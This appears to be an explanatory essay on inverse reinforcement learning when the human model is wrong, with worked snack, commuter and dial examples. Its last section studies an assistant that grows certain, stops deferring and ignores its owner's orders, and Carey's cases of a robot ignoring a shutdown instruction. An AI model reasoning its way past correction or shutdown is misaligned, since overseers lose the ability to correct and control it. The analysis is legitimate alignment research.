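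Skalse and Abate measure the distance between two reward functions after removing differences that don't affect the ranking of policies. They replace each reward function with the smallest one that differs from it only by potential shaping and by shifting reward between outcomes, scale the result to length 1, and take half the straight-line distance between the two. A distance of 0 means the same ranking, 1 means the opposite ranking, and two unrelated reward functions are about 0.5 apart. They proved that if the assumed discount factor differs at all from the true one, the inferred reward function can't be guaranteed to be within 0.5 of the true one.

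Suppose a commuter can go straight home, which is worth 0, or take a detour with two legs. Her discount factor is 0.95, and she values the whole detour at 1. Her choices reveal this total but not how it divides between the legs. An observer who assumes a discount factor of 0.9 might conclude that the first leg is worth 91 and the second −100, since 91 − 0.9 × 100 = 1. With her real discount factor, those rewards make the detour worth 91 − 95 = −4, so a machine that used them would take her straight home. A smaller error in the discount factor can cause the same reversal if the inferred rewards are larger. If her real discount factor were 0.91, for example, rewards of 901 and −1,000 would be enough.

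The two mistakes cancel if the machine keeps planning with a discount factor of 0.9 on the same roads, because it then calculates the detour's value as 1, as she does. But in that case it could have just copied her. The mistakes cause harm when someone corrects the discount factor or uses the inferred rewards elsewhere.

The example also depends on enormous rewards that nearly cancel. If the observer knows that every leg is worth between −10 and 10, using a discount factor of 0.9 instead of 0.95 can shift the value of the detour by at most 0.5, and he still gets her preference right. Skalse and Abate accept that limiting the candidate reward functions may avoid the problem, provided that the true one stays among them. They also point out that studies disagree widely about how steeply people discount, so the observer is unlikely to know γ exactly.

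Assuming the wrong transition probabilities can do the same kind of damage. Skalse and Abate describe a grid with a slippery floor, where a person who tries to step right moves straight right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right with equal probability. Suppose one reward function gives 1 for each of these moves, and another gives −1 for the straight move and 2 for each diagonal. Moves to the left have the opposite rewards. Both functions give an average of 1 for a step to the right, so people with either one behave identically. On a dry floor every step goes straight, so the first function rewards going right and the second rewards going left. An observer who wrongly thinks the floor is dry will see a woman keep going right and conclude that she likes moving straight right, when she may like only the diagonals.

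All of this assumes exponential discounting. In *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Agents with Non-Exponential Discounting* (2025), Skalse and Abate studied hyperbolic discounting and similar patterns, which fit people better. They proved that under such discounting, behaviour generally provides too little information about the reward function to identify the best policy, so inference can fail even when the human model is correct.

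### How a tiny change in behaviour can reverse the conclusion

Skalse and Abate also considered errors that change the person's behaviour only slightly. A Boltzmann chooser with β = 1 takes fruit over cake 50.25% of the time if fruit is worth 0.01 more to her, and 49.75% of the time if it is worth 0.01 less. A change of half a percentage point in her behaviour therefore reverses the inferred ranking. They proved that any model in which behaviour varies smoothly with reward has this weakness, including the Boltzmann and maximum causal entropy models. Excluding small rewards doesn't help, because large rewards can cancel and leave only a slight preference between policies.

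This reversal does little harm to someone who is nearly indifferent, because she loses only 0.01 from getting the wrong snack. But the same choices could come from a careless woman (β = 0.01) who values fruit one point above cake, and she would lose 100 times as much.

Hong and colleagues found another way that a small error in the human model can mislead reward inference, even reversing a strong preference. Suppose a listener sets the volume on a dial with a million positions. According to the observer's model, people who like quiet music pick a position in the lower half 90% of the time and one in the upper half 10% of the time, with every position within a half equally likely. For people who like loud music, the percentages are reversed. Real people fit this model, except that those who like quiet music pick position 731,000 once in a thousand times. If the observer sees that position,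 he will use his model to calculate odds of 9 to 1 that the listener likes loud music, while the true odds are over 500 to 1 that she likes it quiet.

Their theorem generalises this. For any assumed model, any data and any limit on the model's error, however small, they can construct a true human model that stays within the limit but leaves the inferred reward wrong by at least half the range of possible values. (The paper states a larger minimum error, which is impossible when the inferred value lies in the middle of the range.) The observed actions are the most likely ones under the true model, so the error isn't due to an unlucky sample in the usual sense.

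The theorem requires continuous actions, such as positions on a dial, because the quirk must add a lot of probability at one point and very little overall. It also requires the quirk to fall exactly on the actions the observer happens to see. Hong and colleagues consider this unlikely in practice, and it is hard to see why anyone would favour position 731,000 over 731,001. Position 731,000 also turns up only about once in a thousand evenings, so the average harm is small.

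### When the error stays in proportion

The hopeful result of Hong and colleagues concerns that average. They measure the error in the human model by the Kullback–Leibler divergence D, which is the average of log(true probability / assumed probability) over the actions that the person takes. It is 0 when the model is right. If θ is the number that the observer wants to infer about her reward function, then under one condition

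average of (inferred θ − true θ)² ≤ (2/c) × D

The condition is strong log-concavity, which means that the log-probability of each action must curve downwards everywhere as θ varies, with a curvature of at least c. Each choice is then evidence for a single region of θ.

With plenty of data, the argument is short. The wrong model fits the behaviour best at the inferred θ. Even there it can't predict better than the true model does, so its average log-probability is at most D higher than at the true θ. But because of the curvature, moving a distance x away from the top of the hill lowers the average by at least (c/2) × x². Hence x² can't exceed 2D/c. (The printed proof averages one term over the wrong distribution. The argument given here avoids that step and needs the condition only for the assumed model.)

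The bound applies to the squared error, so D has to fall to a quarter of its value to halve the limit on the error itself. An error within the bound can still be serious, as in the snack counter example. Let θ be the value of cake minus the value of fruit. The woman's θ is −1, but the display adds 2 to the pull of cake, so she takes cake 73% of the time, while a Boltzmann model with β = 1 predicts 27%. This gives D = 0.46. If θ can lie anywhere from −2 to 2, c is 0.105, and the bound limits the error to about 3.0. The observer infers a θ of 1, so the actual error is 2, which is within the bound but reverses her preference. For the bound to guarantee that he gets the order right, the display's pull would have to be below about 0.67.

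If θ can range from −5 to 5, c drops to 0.0066 and the limit on the squared error becomes 16 times as large for the same D. This happens because someone with a strong preference nearly always makes the same choice whether the gap is 4 or 5, so it is hard to infer the gap's size from her choices.

Strong log-concavity can also fail completely. Suppose a guest must choose between two doors. One leads to a corridor with a party, worth θ to her, and a library, worth 10 − θ. The other leads to a café worth 6. She prefers the corridor if θ is below 4 or above 6, and the café if θ is between them. An observer who sees her choose the corridor can explain her choice equally well with a low θ or a high one, and a slight error in his model of her can switch his estimate from one to the other. Hong and colleagues give a 3-by-3 grid with this structure, in which going up is the best move when θ is at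 most 4 or at least 6. They describe the condition informally as requiring that once an action becomes less appealing as θ rises, it never becomes more appealing again.

They also bounded D for particular biases. If the person's discount factor is γ* and the observer assumes γ̃,

D ≤ 2 × (number of actions) × (largest reward) × |γ̃ − γ*| / [(1 − γ̃)(1 − γ*)]

This bound shows that the model's error shrinks with the error in the discount factor, but it can be too loose to use. With two actions, rewards between −1 and 1, and discount factors of 0.9 and 0.95, it allows a D of up to 40, although D can't exceed 20 even for the worst possible behaviour. The bound therefore gives no information in this case.

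### Tests on grids and a landing game

To see whether the error stays small in practice, Hong and colleagues simulated biased people on three 8-by-4 grids. Each grid had a goal worth 3, a closer waypoint worth 1, and lava worth 0. Moves went astray 30% of the time. The observer knew everything except the goal's value, which it assumed was between 1 and 4. Some simulated people underestimated how often their moves would go astray, so they headed for the distant goal too readily. Others were short-sighted and settled for the waypoint too readily. The observer treated both kinds as noisily optimal. D and the error in the inferred value both grew with the bias, and the error was always small when D was small.

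They found the same in Lunar Lander, where the unknown number was the horizontal position of the landing pad. They simulated pilots who misjudged the power of their engines and pilots who had not finished learning to fly. Neither bias produced a large error in the inferred position when D was small.

For the test with real people, Hong and colleagues recorded 10 volunteers, including members of their own lab and institute. The volunteers tended to misjudge gravity and crashed before they moved far enough sideways. Hong and colleagues trained a network to imitate the pooled recordings and treated it as the true human policy. They gave the observer a series of human models: a near-optimal pilot, the imitation network itself, and mixtures of the two. The error in the inferred landing site shrank as the model got closer to the network.

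Nobody designed the mistakes in this test, which makes it more convincing than the simulations. But the observer had to infer only one number, from a small range. The models also improved in a convenient way, since each better model contained a larger share of the right answer. A researcher who improves a human model might instead fix one error and leave another that used to offset it. Similarly, in Milli and Dragan's example, a better predictor of tea and coffee drinkers led to worse inferences. The experiments support the claim that small errors are often harmless, but not the stronger claim that every improvement in prediction helps.

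### Why both results hold

The two groups disagree partly because they measure error in the inferred reward differently. Hong and colleagues use the squared difference between the inferred and true reward parameters, while Skalse and Abate compare how the two rewards rank policies. Two simple cases show how much these measures can differ.

| Case | True preference | Inferred preference | Squared difference | Ranking distance |
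|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly indifferent person, slight bias | Fruit by 0.01 | Cake by 0.01 | 0.0004 | 1 (reversed) |
| True β is 2, observer assumes 1 | Fruit by 1 | Fruit by 2 | 1 | 0 (identical) |

Skalse and Abate criticise the squared difference for this reason. Their own measure has the opposite fault for some purposes, because it treats reversing a trivial preference as seriously as reversing an important one. It also ignores the strength of preferences, which a machine needs to compare them across people.

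Skalse and Abate require a guarantee to hold for every candidate reward function, so one bad pair is enough to break it. Hong and colleagues instead average over the data that one person would produce, and they assume that a single reward function fits best. That assumption rules out the commuter's detour, where many pairs of rewards explain her choices equally well. Skalse and Abate object that most real problems have such ties, and that Hong and colleagues' other assumption, strong log-concavity, is opaque and hasn't been shown to hold in typical cases. Hong and colleagues regard ties as a separate problem and list both assumptions as limitations.

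The more optimistic result is therefore a reasonable guide when the designer has to infer one or two numbers with known limits, such as where someone wants to land or how she trades time against tolls. It is a poor guide when a neural network can assign almost any reward to any step, because the data then can't rule out large rewards that cancel in one environment but not in another. Freedman and colleagues' simulations of wrong choice sets are also consistent with this, since most of those errors did no harm and a few did a lot of harm.

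Skalse and Abate recommend examining learned reward functions before using them, combining behavioural data with other evidence, and planning in ways that account for possible errors in the reward function. A designer can at least repeat the inference with several plausible discount factors. If the commuter's machine takes the detour under some of them and drives straight home under others, the recordings aren't enough to determine what she wants.

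### Keeping every reward function that fits

Another response is to assume less about how people err. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) use no formula for human error. The designer only specifies a limit ε on how far each demonstrator can fall short of the best possible reward. The observer keeps the feasible reward set, which contains every reward function under which all the demonstrators stay within their limits. The rewards must be nonnegative and sum to 1, which fixes their scale.

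At the snack counter, let a be the reward of cake and b the reward of fruit, with a + b = 1. The woman takes cake 70% of the time. Her average loss is 0.3 × (a − b) if cake is better, because she sometimes takes fruit, and 0.7 × (b − a) if fruit is better. With ε = 0.1, the feasible set contains every reward function in which cake's reward exceeds fruit's by at most 0.33 or fruit's exceeds cake's by at most 0.14. The observer can't tell which she prefers, only that she doesn't prefer either very strongly.

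But suppose fruit is worth twice as much to her as cake, so that b is 0.67 and a is 0.33. Her shortfall is then 0.7 × 0.33, or 0.23, and a limit of 0.1 excludes the true reward function. A limit of 0.25 would include it, but would also allow cake to be worth up to 0.83 more than fruit. The designer no longer has to know about the display, but he does have to know how much she loses because of it, which depends on the reward function he is trying to find.

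Adding demonstrators can narrow the set of candidate reward functions but never widen it. Kim and colleagues proved that the observer can recover reward functions that make the truly optimal behaviour optimal, even if every demonstrator is far from optimal. The proof assumes that the limits assigned to the demonstrators are correct and that the demonstrators together rule out every bad candidate. For example, if each person in a city knows only one short cut, each is a poor guide to the whole city, but together they can show that all the short cuts are worth taking.

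They tested a version of this on a 20-by-20 grid with 20 portals, where each simulated demonstrator knew only one portal. They measured how far the best route under the inferred rewards fell short of optimal. As the number of demonstrators rose from 1 to 20, the shortfall dropped from 0.389 to 0.043. With a maximum entropy method it barely changed, from 0.564 to 0.550, because that method gives high rewards to whatever demonstrators do often, and most of them took the long way round. The comparison assumed β = 1 for all demonstrators, so a fitted β might have done better.

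In a second test, five simulated demonstrators each knew how to use one of five arithmetic tools, and a small language model learned to score answers from their examples. It scored the fully correct answer above one with a small mistake in 70% of cases on average, compared with 32% for the maximum entropy method. Giving every answer the same score would have achieved 50%.

A feasible set usually contains many reward functions, including one that gives everything the same reward, so the machine still has to choose among them. Kim and colleagues choose the one that gives the demonstrators the largest advantage over a poor baseline, such as random behaviour. At the snack counter, this favours the reward function with the largest lead for cake, because the woman takes cake more often than a coin toss would. With a limit of 0.25, the observer keeps her true preference in the set but then selects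 a reward function that puts cake ahead by 0.83. This selection step brings back the assumption that people want what they usually do. Kim and colleagues suggest treating unknown limits as settings to tune against validation results, which works for a task with a known goal but not for finding out what someone wants.

### When an assistant stops deferring

A wrong human model can also affect whether people are able to correct the machine. An assistant that is unsure what its owner wants has a reason to ask her, and to obey if she overrules it, because her answer is evidence about her reward function. The reason weakens as the assistant becomes more certain. If bringing the wrong snack costs her 1, then asking first is worth

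(probability that the assistant is wrong) × 1

as long as she answers correctly. If asking costs 0.01 in annoyance, the assistant should ask only while it sees more than a 1% chance of being wrong.

Suppose the assistant assumes a Boltzmann chooser with β = 1, but its owner is the fruit lover tempted by the display. After she chooses cake seven times and fruit three times, it estimates a 1.8% chance that bringing cake would be wrong, so it still asks her. After 73 cakes and 27 fruits, the odds for cake are e⁴⁶ to 1, and it stops asking. If she then tells it to bring fruit, it concludes that the order is probably a mistake. Even if it assumes that she gives orders carefully, with β = 5, each order multiplies the odds for fruit by only e⁵, or about 148. She would have to ask for fruit ten times before it obeyed.

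In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), a game between a human and a robot introduced by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot follows an instruction to shut down because the instruction is evidence about which actions are valuable. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2018) presents cases in which a programmer's error in the set of possible reward functions removes that incentive, so the robot ignores the instruction even though it is still trying to do what the person wants. Carey argues that shutdown should depend on weaker assumptions, such as the correctness of one small, verified module, instead of on the whole prior and reward model. He also acknowledges that simple ways of adding such a guarantee run into difficulties.

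One reply is that obedience has drawbacks too. In *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017), Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed that when people give imperfect orders, a robot that infers their preferences can do better than one that follows every order literally. A robot that always obeyed would bring cake whenever the display tempted its owner to ask for it. But they also found that this advantage weakens when the robot is wrong about which features of the world people care about. They suggest that robots should decide for themselves when to obey but err on the side of obedience, and they explore how a robot could detect that its model is wrong. A robot that keeps disagreeing with its owner's orders before it has much evidence has reason to suspect its own model.

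Another reply is to give the assistant more than one human model. Suppose it assigns 1% probability to a model in which seeing the cake makes her more likely to choose it. More days of watching her at the same counter can't distinguish that model from the Boltzmann one, so the odds that she prefers cake level off near 99 to 1 instead of growing without limit. A single careful request for fruit is then enough to reverse the assistant's conclusion, however long it has watched her. This protection works only if the designer thought of the display's effect, or of something else that predicts the same choices. The assistant can still become certain of the wrong preference because of influences nobody thought of, and Carey's separate shutdown module would have to cover those cases.
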